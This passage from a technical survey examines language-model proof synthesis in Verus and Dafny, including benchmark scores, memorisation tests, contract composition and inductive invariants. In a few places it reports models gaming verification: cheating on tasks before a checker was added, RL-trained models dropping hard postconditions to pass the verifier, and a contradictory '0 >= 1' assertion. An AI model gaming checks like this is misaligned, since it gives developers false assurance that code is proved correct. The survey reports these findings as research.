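Even the stronger models depended heavily on the verifier. Only 3% of Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs took a single run of Verus, and in one case it ran Verus 50 times before it succeeded. Without access to the standard library and the checker, it proved noticeably fewer tasks, and the drop was larger for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. The checker also reduced cheating, from 14% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4.5 to below 1.5% for every model. Yang and colleagues did not count the remaining cases as successes.

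Another comparison shows how much a coding agent adds. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* tested Sonnet 4.5 with the same fixed procedure of sampling and debugging as on VerusBench, and left out three of the projects because it had used them for training. Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% on the remaining projects. On those projects, Yang and colleagues' figures work out to about 83% for Sonnet 4.5 with the general agent, which could read the library and run Verus any number of times.

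The same model still scored lower on system functions than on short programs. The procedure that scored 54% on system functions scored 76% on VerusBench. Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% on system functions with the general agent, compared with 92% on HumanEval-Verus.

### Scores by project and the effect of size

The table below lists the projects by the average length of their task files. All scores are for the general coding agent.

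| Project | Lines per file | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil, temporal-logic library | 84 | 25% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Node replication | 99 | 48% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Vest | 99 | 27% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory allocator | 138 | 15% | 60% | 90% | 94% |
| IronKV | 414 | 25% | 62% | 84% | 96% |
| Storage | 546 | 10% | 33% | 78% | 97% |
| NRKernel | 1,190 | 14% | 39% | 74% | 91% |
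| Atmosphere | 1,302 | 9% | 43% | 83% | 93% |
| Anvil, controllers | 4,016 | 11% | 16% | 37% | 83% |

Models generally succeed less often on longer files. Yang and colleagues found moderate correlations between file length and success, from -0.27 to -0.50, for the four models other than Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5. They left Opus 4.5 out of this analysis because it failed so rarely.

File length is probably not the only cause. The Anvil controllers have the longest files, but they also have some of the most difficult properties to prove. Atmosphere's files are slightly longer than NRKernel's, yet Sonnet 4.5 did better on Atmosphere. Opus 4.5 improved most over Sonnet 4.5 on the controllers, scoring 83% compared with Sonnet's 37%.

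*ExVerus* (2026) describes one of the hard cases, a file of 4,179 lines with six lemmas about temporal logic. The coding agent first left the proof body empty, and Verus reported that one precondition of a lemma did not hold. The agent tried alternatives for more than 16 minutes, then concluded that the available axioms were insufficient. This conclusion was very likely wrong, because the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench come from functions with accepted human proofs.

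Opus 4.5 failed 52 of the 849 tasks. Weaker configurations solved 15 of those, so some of the failures were probably bad luck rather than a firm limit of the model. No configuration solved the other 37, of which 14 are from NRKernel, 9 from the Anvil controllers and 8 from Atmosphere. Yang and colleagues examined Sonnet 4.5's failures and found recurring trouble with inductive invariants, closed definitions, and macros that generate code.

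Repeating a run helps a little. On three of the harder projects, Sonnet 4.5 solved about 10% of the tasks it had failed earlier when given a second attempt. On a sample of 100 tasks, o4-mini in the custom system solved about 40 in each run and 56 across three runs.

### Testing for memorisation with Atmosphere

Seven of the eight projects were public before the tests, so the models could have seen the human proofs during training. The eighth was Atmosphere, whose developers gave Yang and colleagues the code in late November 2025, before releasing it. That was too late for the code to be in the training data of any of the five proprietary models.

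Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of the Atmosphere tasks and Opus 4.5 proved 93%, almost the same as their scores on the whole benchmark. The whole benchmark includes several easy projects, so NRKernel is a better comparison. It is also operating-system code and has files of similar length, but it was already public. If memorisation explained much of the models' success, they should have scored higher on NRKernel than on Atmosphere, but both scored slightly lower.

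The proofs also differ from the human ones. Yang and colleagues compared the lines that Sonnet 4.5 added with those that people had added, and the median overlap was 6.5% of all the lines that either had written. This is weaker evidence against memorization than the Atmosphere scores, because a model could remember the idea of a proof and write it differently.

Atmosphere also contained proofs that its developers had not finished, so there was no human version for a model to memorize. One file had ten lemmas without proofs, and Sonnet 4.5 completed it in 12 minutes. It correctly identified five lemmas whose statements needed changes, including one that was false for lists with repeated elements. The model also completed the unfinished proofs of 23 of 25 other functions.

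In 17 of those 25 functions, the developers had already written much of the proof and used `assume` for the rest. Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of these proofs, but only 6 when it had to start from scratch without the partial proof. The drop is much larger than one would expect from the benchmark averages, and it shows how much a model can benefit when people have already chosen the proof's structure.

Atmosphere is now public, so it cannot serve as the same kind of check for newer models. Researchers could repeat the test with other unpublished code, because the extraction method works on any project that Verus can build.

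### Whether models still fail on systems code

The strongest models can now prove most of the individual functions taken from real systems when given the contracts and helper lemmas. GPT-4o and o4-mini could prove short programs but failed on real systems. Opus 4.5 is about a year old, so the best models in late 2026 could probably exceed its 94%. Microsoft maintains a public leaderboard for VerusBench and VeruSAGE-Bench, which *About the Leaderboard* describes as a way to track this progress.

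The whole rise from 20% to 94% cannot be attributed to better models. RVBench and VeruSAGE-Bench both include IronKV and Vest, but they use different functions from these projects. RagVerus, using GPT-4o, proved 21% of the IronKV tasks and 18% of the Vest tasks, while Opus 4.5 proved 96% and 100%. GPT-4o had four calls and depended on an imperfect search, whereas Opus 4.5 had all the relevant definitions in one file and could run the verifier repeatedly.

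The results within VeruSAGE-Bench are better evidence about the models, because the tasks and the general agent's instructions stayed the same. Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 77 points higher than o4-mini (April 2025).

Verifying a whole system is much harder than scoring well on these tasks. People had already chosen the design, written the specifications and divided the work into functions that could be proved. In most cases they had also removed the bugs, since each task comes from code that Verus had accepted. When a proof fails on a new system, the developer can't assume that the code is correct.

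Yang and colleagues were able to remove one part of this support, the helper lemmas. Of the 460 functions whose human proofs use these lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved 92% with them. Without them it proved 87%, at a much higher cost. The team has no evidence that models can turn a goal for a whole project into suitable contracts and lemmas while also fixing bugs in the code.

### Missing assertions in Dafny projects

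There is less evidence on real Dafny code, and it comes from an older model. *Laurel* (Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) studied three codebases that Amazon engineers maintain: a library of common Dafny functions, the specification of the authorization language Cedar, and a library of random-number algorithms. Together they have about 33,000 lines, with 2,613 assertions and only 108 loop invariants. As in the Verus systems, most of the proof work is in lemmas, which rarely contain loops.

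The team removed assertions one at a time and kept the cases where the proof then failed, which gave 145 tasks. GPT-4o had ten attempts to supply an assertion to make the proof work again. Supplying an assertion is a much smaller job than a VeruSAGE-Bench task, because the rest of the proof is still there.

One example concerns a function that reads decimal numbers. Given the text "123.456", it should return "123" and leave ".456". The lemma says that this works for any string of digits before the point, and its proof uses induction. It removes the first digit and calls itself on the rest. Dafny does not accept this until the programmer asserts that

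"123" + "." + "456" = "1" + ("23" + "." + "456")

or rather the general version of this for any digits. The fact is obvious to a person, but without it the solver does not connect the full string with the shorter one in the recursive call.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 6.2% of the tasks. It often put its assertion in the wrong place and sometimes tried to change the contract. Including Dafny's error message in the prompt raised the success rate to about 15%, and giving the model new error messages after failed attempts raised it to 29.6%.

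The team's tool, Laurel, uses the error message to work out where the assertion should go and marks the place for the model. This alone gave a success rate of 34.4%. Adding six assertions from similar proofs in the same codebase raised it to 56.6%. Six assertions chosen at random from the codebase gave 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from showing the model how the project writes its assertions, and less from picking the most similar ones.

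Some of the remaining failures were due to missing information. One assertion had to call the function `inferArith2`, which appeared nowhere else in the lemma. GPT-4o guessed the name `inferArith` from the examples, but no function with that name exists. A coding agent that can search the project could have found the correct name, so many of these failures might disappear with current tools.

Newer Dafny scores mostly come from short programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that DafnyBench does not fully test proofs that depend on a larger repository, and Mugnier and colleagues report that 26% of DafnyBench programs need no assertions or invariants. Models have generally done better in Dafny than in Verus on short programs, so the strongest models might do at least as well on functions from Dafny systems as they do on VeruSAGE-Bench.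 This remains a guess because there is no comparable benchmark for Dafny systems. IronFleet's original code would be an obvious source for one.

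## Proving code that depends on other modules

A proof about one function in a large system usually depends on code in other files. A model has to find the relevant definitions and lemmas, and it has to reason about some functions from their contracts alone because the verifier ignores their bodies. If one of those contracts is too weak, somebody has to notice and strengthen it.

The single-file tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench involve no searching, but they do require reasoning from contracts.

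### A contract that is too weak for its caller

The Dafny method `FindMax` below returns the largest element of an array. `BestPlayer` uses it and the `IndexOf` method shown earlier to find the position of the highest score.

```
method FindMax(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
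    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}

method BestPlayer(scores: array<int>) returns (p: int)
  requires scores.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= p < scores.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < scores.Length ==> scores[k] <= scores[p]
{
  var top := FindMax(scores);
  p := IndexOf(scores, top);
}
```

The code of both methods is correct, but Dafny accepts only `FindMax`. The contract of `FindMax` guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. For the scores 3 and 5, the code returns 5, but the contract would also allow 9. `IndexOf` would not find 9 and would return -1, which is not a valid position. Dafny uses only the contract when it checks `BestPlayer`, so it cannot rule this out. No assertion or lemma inside `BestPlayer` can help, because the missing fact does not follow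 from the contract.

`FindMax` needs another postcondition, which states that the result occurs in the array:

`ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m`

Dafny now accepts `BestPlayer` but rejects `FindMax`, whose proof was finished a moment ago. Its loop invariants contain nothing about where `m` came from, so the loop needs a third one:

`invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m`

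Before the loop, `m` equals `a[0]`, so k = 0 works. If an iteration copies `a[i]` into `m`, k = i works afterwards; otherwise, the old k still works.

The error appeared in one method, but fixing it required two changes to the other. The new postcondition cannot invalidate the proofs of other callers, although the extra fact may slow the solver down. Adding a precondition is riskier, because every existing caller then has to prove it.

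Some contracts avoid this problem by stating the exact result. In Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* course materials, a doubling method's contract guarantees that it returns 2x, which is all any caller could need to know about it.

A benchmark with one fixed contract per function does not test any of this. If the task were `FindMax` with its weak contract, a model could pass by supplying the two original invariants, and no caller would show that the contract is too weak. With the strong contract, the model would have to find the third invariant, but the contract would already state what callers need. The contracts in VeruSAGE-Bench come from finished systems, and models may not change them.

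### DafnyComp

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, introduced DafnyComp to test whether models can write contracts that fit together. Some of the same researchers then studied it in more detail. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, describe how they assembled the programs:

- They took Python solutions to LeetCode problems and kept 1,847 functions that have one input, one output, at least ten lines and a fair amount of branching.
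- They joined two to five functions in a chain, so that the output of each function is the input of the next. They discarded chains whose types did not match or whose tests failed, which left 1,200 programs.
- Claude Sonnet 4 translated the programs into Dafny piece by piece, with contracts and proof annotations, and had up to ten rounds of repair. Dafny accepted 564 of the results.
- The researchers kept 300 of these, and removed the contract of every function.

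The model under test must write all the missing contracts so that the whole program verifies. Everything is in one file, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. The task is difficult because each function must guarantee whatever the next one requires.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models. With eight attempts per program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 7% of the programs, Claude Sonnet 4 verified 3.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro verified 2%. The other ten, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each verified 1% or less. The paper reports an average of 3.69%, but its figures for the 13 models average about 1.3%.

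The revised version (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title, adds 100 programs with branching call structures. On the original 300 chains, its best score with eight attempts is 2%, compared with 7% in the first version. Both scores are very low, but the exact scores are not reliable enough to rank the models.

The failures resemble the `FindMax` example. Xu and colleagues classified 900 of them, using automated error analysis and a manual check of one in ten:

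| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A contract is missing something that another function needs, or is otherwise too weak or too strong | 39.2% |
| The contracts or annotations contradict the code | 21.7% |
| An inductive argument breaks down, for example because a loop does not preserve its invariant | 14.1% |
| Other, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% |

In one case from the first group, a model wrote a contract for a function that sums a number's digits, but left out the postcondition that the result is never negative. The next function in the chain required a non-negative input, so the program failed verification even though the code of both functions was correct. In a case from the second group, a model inserted the assertion `0 >= 1` into otherwise reasonable code.

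The way Xu and colleagues built their benchmark is evidence against their argument that the low scores point to a limit in the architecture of current models. During construction, Claude Sonnet 4 produced accepted contracts for all 300 programs by working in small pieces and reading Dafny's error messages. In the test, it had to write every contract at once without feedback, and it succeeded on 3.3%. Its job was easier during construction because it was also writing the Dafny code, but a model that could not reason across functions at all would not have got through 564 programs.

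Training also improves results. Yan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Dafny programs, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning that used Dafny's verdicts to set rewards. The model verified 14.0% of the DafnyComp programs in one attempt, compared with 8.3% after training on examples alone and 2.7% for the Claude model that had annotated the training data. Most of the training programs were translated from Python in a similar way to the DafnyComp programs, so familiarity with their style may account for some of the gain.

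When Yan and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the verifier, it learned to leave out postconditions that were hard to prove. They therefore added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference. Writing pre and post for the reference contract, and pre′ and post′ for the model's, the two conditions are:

pre → pre′

pre → (post′ → post)

The new contract must accept every input that the reference accepts, and on those inputs it must guarantee at least as much. The strengthened contract of `FindMax` meets this standard when the original is the reference, but not the reverse. The trained model's contracts met it for 7.7% of DafnyComp programs, about half of the 14.0% that verified.

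Nobody appears to have published DafnyComp scores for models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5. Breen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026, but on DafnyBench and competition problems. The 2025 DafnyComp study tested models no newer than the middle of that year and gave them no access to the verifier. In Faria and colleagues' study, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote accepted contracts for nearly all of the short programs once they could read error messages. With the same feedback, these two models would probably score far above 7% on DafnyComp.

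### Closed definitions

Verus developers can also hide definitions on purpose. The official guide illustrates this in *spec functions* with `min`, a specification function that returns the smaller of two integers. Another module can prove that `min(10, 20)` equals 10 if the function is open, because the verifier can expand the definition. If the function is closed, that module can prove little more than that `min(10, 20)` equals itself.

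The module that contains `min` can provide a lemma instead. The lemma in the guide states that the minimum is no larger than either input. Its proof is empty because the body of `min` is visible inside that module. The other module can then call the lemma to prove that `min(10, 20)` is at most 10.

The verifier still can't prove in the other module that the result equals 10, because the lemma doesn't guarantee that the minimum is one of the two inputs. A result of 4 would also satisfy the lemma. The first contract of `FindMax` had the same omission, and the fix is again to state a stronger property in the module that contains the definition.

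Hiding a definition's body from other modules lets the owner rewrite it without breaking proofs elsewhere, as long as the lemmas still hold. It also gives the solver fewer facts to handle. Verus' *Modules, hiding, opaque, reveal* recommends closed definitions, which hide the body this way, when other modules need only the public lemmas. Verus also has opaque definitions, which hide the body even within its own module until a proof reveals it. Developers use these mainly to control the solver's workload.

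NRKernel, the verified page-table code, contains many closed definitions. Yang and colleagues examined the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed there and found that the model tended to keep trying to read the hidden bodies, without recognizing that the available lemmas were sufficient. Reading a closed body would not have solved the problem, because Verus does not use it when checking a proof in another module.

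Of the 14 NRKernel functions that no configuration could prove, 13 came with the contracts of the helper lemmas from the human proof, so a shortage of lemmas is not the main explanation for the hardest cases. Closed definitions are only part of what makes NRKernel difficult, because Atmosphere also relies heavily on them and Sonnet 4.5 did better there. Opus 4.5 proved 91% of the NRKernel tasks, so it has overcome most of these difficulties, whatever their causes.

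### How KVerus finds definitions and lemmas

A model working on a complete project has to find the right lemmas before it can use them in a proof. KVerus, from May 2026, finds them for the model. It was developed with CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Rust operating system Asterinas. The Asterinas developers have accepted proofs that KVerus generated.

One of the CortenMM lemmas shows what such a search has to find. The proofs treat the page table as a tree with four levels. The lemma is about the path from the root to the part of the tree that covers a given range of memory addresses. It states that every node on the path is valid and that the path has 5 - g nodes, where g is called the guard level.

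The proof that KVerus generated takes these steps:

1. A lemma about address ranges establishes that g is between 1 and 4.
2. Another lemma gives the number of steps below the root, which is 4 - g. With the root itself, the path has 1 + (4 - g) = 5 - g nodes.
3. A third lemma shows that the root is valid.
4. A fourth shows the same for every later node.

Each step is short, but the definitions and lemmas are spread across the project, and many lemmas have no comments explaining what they are for.

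KVerus first builds a dependency graph whose nodes are functions, lemmas, types and other definitions. An arrow from one node to another means that checking the first may require information about the second. KVerus then follows the arrows up to three steps from the function to be proved and adds the definitions it reaches to the prompt. This includes indirect dependencies without including the whole project.

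The graph cannot find every useful lemma, because the unfinished proof does not call any lemmas yet. KVerus therefore also searches lemmas by meaning. It prompts the model to write a short English description of each uncommented lemma, based on its name and contract. For the first lemma in the list above, the description is that the guard level of a well-formed range is always between 1 and 4. When KVerus starts a proof, the model summarises the facts the proof needs, and KVerus retrieves lemmas with similar descriptions.

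A third component of KVerus indexes the official Verus documentation by topic and, after a failed attempt, retrieves the page that matches the error. In one example, the page explained that loops in Verus do not inherit preconditions, and the model used this rule to repair an overflow error.

### Results with and without each part

*KVerus* reports tests on three sets of tasks that depend on other files. Like KVerus, the comparison system used Claude Sonnet 4. It could respond to Verus's error messages up to ten times but had no access to the rest of the project or the documentation. A task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The last three columns show results with one part of KVerus removed.

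| Benchmark | Tasks | Repeated prompting | KVerus | No dependency graph | No lemma search | No Verus documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSpec-Bench | 104 | 10 | 81 | 42 | 63 | 75 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| CortenMM | 166 | 5 | 52 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| All | 359 | 16 (4.5%) | 183 (51.0%) | 102 | 121 | 99 |

The total of 51.0% depends heavily on MathSpec-Bench, mathematics translated from Lean into Verus. On the two sets of systems code, KVerus proved 102 of 255 tasks, or 40%. It proved 31.3% of the CortenMM tasks, whose human proofs use an average of 13.9 lemmas.

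On CortenMM, the model needed both the relevant lemmas and the definitions they mention. Removing the dependency graph, which supplies the definitions, cut the number of proofs from 52 to 10, and removing the lemma search cut it to 7.

For the memory allocator, by contrast, removing either search made no real difference, but removing the documentation reduced the number of proofs from 50 to 2. Sonnet 4 mainly needed help with Verus's syntax and proof techniques, which have nothing to do with dependence on other modules. The single proof from repeated prompting is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to find code in a project. Removing the documentation also hurt results on short programs, lowering KVerus's score on its HumanEval tasks from 54 of 85 to 4.

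In the RagVerus study, GPT-4o gained almost nothing on IronKV from being given the right lemmas. Sonnet 4, a newer model tested on different projects, clearly benefited from retrieved lemmas when it also had the related definitions. Better retrieval seems to have become more useful as models became able to use the retrieved lemmas.

### Specialised systems and general coding agents

*KVerus* presents specialised software around the model as the way to scale up. But Yang and colleagues' custom system helped only the weaker models, and both Sonnet models did better with a general coding agent.

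With Sonnet 4, the general agent proved 108 functions that the custom system did not, but failed on 55 that the custom system proved. The custom system sometimes overrode a good decision by the model. Its rules for choosing between drafts did not always identify a promising incomplete proof, and its automatic check for cheating occasionally rejected correct proofs.

Both studies include 89 tasks from the same memory allocator, probably the same functions, and both used Sonnet 4. KVerus proved 56% of them. The general agent in Yang and colleagues' study proved 75%, but the conditions were different:

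| Memory allocator, Sonnet 4 | KVerus | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks proved | 50 of 89 (56%) | 75% |
| Runs per task | Three, and any success counts | One |
| Attempts within a run | At most ten repairs | No fixed limit, 11.6 Verus runs on average |
| Project code | Relevant parts retrieved from the project | Every needed definition in one file |
| Verus standard library | Selected lemmas | A full copy to search |

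The three runs give KVerus an advantage in this comparison, although the single file helps the general agent. However, KVerus did just as well on this project without its dependency graph, so the missing definitions probably did not hold it back. The agent's freedom to search the library and keep trying more likely explains most of the gap.

That freedom made the general agent expensive to run, at an average of $6.00 per task on the memory allocator. At Sonnet 4's price, $6.00 buys two million input tokens, while KVerus used about 19,000 tokens per task. Yang and colleagues' custom system also reached 75% with Sonnet 4 on this project, for $0.53 per task. Its designers had studied the memory allocator's proofs and interviewed the allocator's developers before building the system, so it should do well there.

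The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the systems help in different ways. KVerus mostly supplies information, whereas Yang and colleagues' custom system also prescribes which kind of proof step to try next. A strong model may do worse when software restricts its choices but still benefit from a good list of lemmas.

*KVerus* does not show whether a coding agent needs such a list. The comparison system could not open other files, so the difference between 4.5% and 51.0% shows that Sonnet 4 needed more information. An agent that can search the project might find the same information itself. Running a general agent with a current model on CortenMM, both with and without KVerus's search, would test this.

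### Definitions that a macro generates

Sometimes a proof needs a definition that does not appear in the source files. For example, the verified storage project uses a Rust macro (code that generates other code during compilation) to generate functions for the size and alignment of its records.

These facts matter because the project writes records to fixed addresses in persistent memory. Under the C layout rules that the project follows, a record with a 1-byte field followed by an 8-byte field normally takes up 16 bytes. The second field has to start at a multiple of 8, which leaves 7 unused bytes between the two. A proof that uses the sum of the field sizes, 9 bytes, will fail.

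Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with this macro even though it could read the definition. It either could not work out what code the macro would produce or did not recognise that it needed to. Searching the project for the generated functions would not help, because they are generated only during compilation.

The difficulty with the macro looks more like a gap in the tools than a lasting limit on reasoning. Rust programmers can print the code that a macro generates, and an agent could do the same if it recognised the need to. Opus 4.5 proved 97% of the storage tasks, so the macro can no longer be a serious obstacle for that model.

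### Proofs in the original project files

Yang and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which Sonnet 4.5 worked in the original projects instead of in a single prepared file. It used the general coding agent and had to find the relevant code itself.

The model succeeded every time on three IronKV tasks with the project's own proofs removed. It took 1.6 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as with a single file.

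Atmosphere is larger, with more than 150 files in ten folders. The team chose two tasks that the model had already solved in single-file form. The model solved one again, but it took 1.4 times as long and cost 1.8 times as much. The other task involved a function that adds a mapping to a page table. The model used 13.8 million tokens and more than $40 on it in an hour, then reached the agent's usage limit without finishing.

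Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, and the one failure came from a spending limit. The pilot suggests that having to search a project mainly makes proofs slower and more expensive, at least for a model that can already write them. Vero, a benchmark of whole repositories, likewise found that depending on other modules adds little difficulty.

A complete project can make the work easier, because its existing proofs show which lemmas the developers use and how they structure an argument. Yang and colleagues created the repo-level track of the benchmark to let researchers measure both effects on all 849 tasks. They recommend extracting the dependencies into one file first, until agents become cheaper to run on large projects.

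## Invariants that hold across a whole system

Some of the facts a proof needs are about the whole system rather than any single function. In a distributed system, whether one machine can safely act often depends on what the other machines are doing and which messages are still in transit. The proof then needs an invariant, a statement about all the machines and messages that stays true whatever happens next. Finding such an invariant is one of the hardest parts of verifying a system, and most of the benchmarks described so far do not test whether models can do it.

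### What makes an invariant inductive

An invariant of a system is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. An inductive invariant passes a stricter test, which a verifier can check one step at a time. Write Init(s) for "s is a starting state" and Step(s, s′) for "the system can go from s to s′ in one step". A statement Inv is inductive if

Init(s) → Inv(s)

Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → Inv(s′)

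If Inv also implies the safety property that the developer cares about, that property holds forever.

When the verifier checks the second formula, it can assume only that s satisfies Inv, so the check covers every such state, including those the system never reaches. A property can hold in every state the system reaches and still fail the check, because a step from some unreachable state would break it.

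A loop invariant must meet a similar requirement, but only for one loop in one function. Each step is a pass through the loop, and the code determines what happens in it. In a distributed system, the relevant facts are spread across machines and messages, and any of several steps could come next.

### A lock server

Suppose a server lends a single lock to its clients by exchanging messages with them. Let f be 1 if the server has the lock and 0 if it does not. Let h be the number of clients that hold the lock, g the number of grant messages in flight, and r the number of release messages in flight. At the start f is 1 and the others are 0. Four steps are possible:

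| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends a grant | f = 1 | f becomes 0, g rises by 1 |
| A client receives a grant | g ≥ 1 | g falls by 1, h rises by 1 |
| A client gives up the lock and sends a release | h ≥ 1 | h falls by 1, r rises by 1 |
| The server receives a release | r ≥ 1 | r falls by 1, f becomes 1 |

The safety property is h ≤ 1, where h is the number of clients that hold the lock. This is true in every state the system can reach, but it is not inductive. If one client holds the lock and a grant to a second client is in flight, h is 1, but it becomes 2 when the grant arrives. Although the system never reaches this state, h ≤ 1 does not rule it out.

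The natural repair is to rule it out by requiring h + g ≤ 1. Now a different step fails. If the server has the lock while a client also holds it, the server can send a grant, and h + g becomes 2. Adding f to the sum excludes that state, but then the last step fails: if a release is in flight while another client holds the lock, f becomes 1 when the release arrives, and the sum is 2 again. Adding r as well gives a statement that survives. The sum is in fact always exactly 1:

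f + h + g + r = 1

The lock is always in exactly one place. Checking this takes one line per step:

- At the start the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.
- Sending a grant moves the 1 from f to g.
- Receiving a grant moves it from g to h.
- Giving up the lock moves it from h to r.
- When the server receives a release, r falls by 1 and f becomes 1. The sum stays the same only if f was 0 before. It was, because r was at least 1 and the whole sum was 1.

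None of the four numbers can be negative, so h ≤ 1 follows.

The last step shows why a stronger statement can be easier to prove. Inv appears on both sides of the second formula, so strengthening it gives the programmer more to assume before each step as well as more to prove after it. The proof for the last step relies on f having been 0, and "h ≤ 1" does not mention f.

Hawblitzel and colleagues needed an invariant of the same form for IronKV: every key belongs to exactly one machine or one message in transit.

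The lock server's invariant also depends on the network. If the network can lose messages, the sum can drop to 0, so the right invariant is that the sum never exceeds 1. If the network can duplicate messages, no invariant can prove this protocol safe, because a client could give up the lock and later receive an old copy of its grant while another client holds the lock. A real protocol might number the grants so that clients can ignore old ones, and its invariant would then have to cover the numbers too.

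### Why a failed check does not give the missing clause

When a proof fails, Verus shows which assertion or postcondition failed but gives no counterexample (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026, *TLA-Verus*). So when the proof of "h ≤ 1" fails, the programmer has to think of the state with one holder and one grant in flight.

Some other tools can print the state and the step that break a proposed invariant. A model checker, for instance, does this by exploring the states of a small version of the system, such as one with three machines. The programmer still has to decide whether the system can reach the printed state. If it can, the proposed invariant is false, and the protocol may have a bug. Otherwise, the invariant needs another clause, and many clauses would exclude the same state. For example, "No grant is ever in flight" would exclude the bad state of the lock server, but it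 is false in normal operation.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can get stuck here, using the example of two-phase commit, in which several machines vote on whether to carry out a transaction. The coordinator orders a commit if all of them voted yes, and an abort if any voted no or crashed. Part of the safety property is that a machine aborts only if a flag has recorded a no vote or a crash. This is true but not inductive, because it allows a state where the coordinator has ordered an abort but the flag is not set.

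The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure. The model ran out of time after 44 attempts. Its proposals had between 13 and 26 clauses, many of them correct, but they often included a clause stating that an abort order has been issued only if some machine has not voted yes. This clause is too strong because a machine can vote yes and then crash. Each counterexample applied to all the clauses together and did not show which one was wrong, so the model went back and forth between variants.

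### The Anvil controllers

In VeruSAGE-Bench, this problem is most visible in the Anvil controllers. The human-written proofs there often strengthen the required property until it is inductive. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is counter-intuitive for models, as it is for human beginners, because it means trying to prove more than the task requires.

They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proved 37% of the controller tasks, could not do this. They give the same reason for Opus 4.5's failures on 11 of 63 tasks (17%). Its attempt at one of these tasks cost more than $500, and it concluded that the SMT solver could not connect the facts. All nine controller tasks that no configuration solved came with the contracts of the human-written helper lemmas. Without such lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the controller tasks that use them. Missing shared invariants are also a problem in Vero,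 the benchmark of whole repositories.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not separate it from other possible causes. Yang and colleagues examined each of Sonnet 4.5's failures but gave no similar breakdown for Opus 4.5. The controllers also have by far the longest files in the benchmark, and the project's main theorems concern liveness.

Liveness proofs need further arguments in addition to invariants. For the lock server, a liveness property might be that after a client sends a release, the server eventually has the lock again. The invariant alone cannot establish this, because a system in which nothing ever happens also satisfies the invariant. The proof needs a fairness assumption, for example that the network eventually delivers every message. It must then show that the release stays in flight until delivery and that delivery returns the lock to the server. A controller's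 liveness proof chains many such arguments, and a missing invariant can break any of them.

### The CortenMM locking protocol

When the developer supplies the invariants, the remaining job is to prove that each step preserves them. *KVerus* reports on using Claude Sonnet 4 for such proofs in CortenMM, the Asterinas memory manager.

To work on a range of memory, a processor locks the part of the page-table tree below the node that is the root of the range. A cursor records how far the processor has got. The developers describe this protocol in Verus as a state machine with state fields, permitted transitions and invariants. One invariant is that every cursor is in a valid position, and another is that no two processors lock overlapping ranges. Verus requires a separate proof that each transition preserves the invariants.

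The proof for the transition that starts an unlock is typical. The transition changes only one processor's cursor. The proof shows that the cursor's new position is valid and that nothing has changed for the other processors.

KVerus proved 10 of the 15 transitions. When people inspected the other five, they found faults in the specification and no sign that a proof step was missing. The paper describes one of them in detail. If an entry in the page table is empty, the cursor may skip everything below it. The specification of this skip lacked two conditions:

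- The cursor must still be inside the range. Without this condition, a cursor that had already reached the end could skip again and leave its legal positions.
- The skipped node must not be the root of the range. The transition looks up the parent of the node it skips, and the root's parent lies outside the range.

A human expert added both conditions. The failed proofs helped by drawing attention to real mistakes. But a failed proof looks the same whether the transition is wrong, the invariant is too weak or the model has missed a step, and here people had to work out the cause.

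The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could prove that an invariant it was given is preserved, but not that it could have found the invariant itself.

### Threads that share memory

Threads in one program raise the same difficulty as machines on a network, because another thread can act between any two steps of the code. Suppose a counter c starts at 0 and two threads each add 1 to it. After both finish, c should be 2. The condition "c ≤ 2" is true but not inductive, because it allows a state where c is already 2 and one thread still has to add its 1.

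The usual solution is ghost state, extra variables that exist only for the proof and that the compiler removes. Let a be 0 until the first thread has done its addition and 1 afterwards, and let b do the same for the second thread. The inductive invariant is

c = a + b

Each thread has to update its ghost variable in the same indivisible operation that changes c. Otherwise another thread could run while the invariant is false. Only the first thread must be allowed to change a, which guarantees that a is still 0 before that thread's addition. When both threads are done, a and b are 1, so c is 2.

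In Verus, permission to change a ghost variable or to access a piece of memory is a ghost value. Rust's ownership rules stop a thread from copying it, so two threads cannot both have exclusive access. VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out these permission-based interfaces and the state-machine macros, but *VerusWeave*, from November 2026, covers both.

Its 75 focused tasks come from the verified memory allocator, the node replication library, the Asterinas verification library and Verus's own examples. They are of two types:

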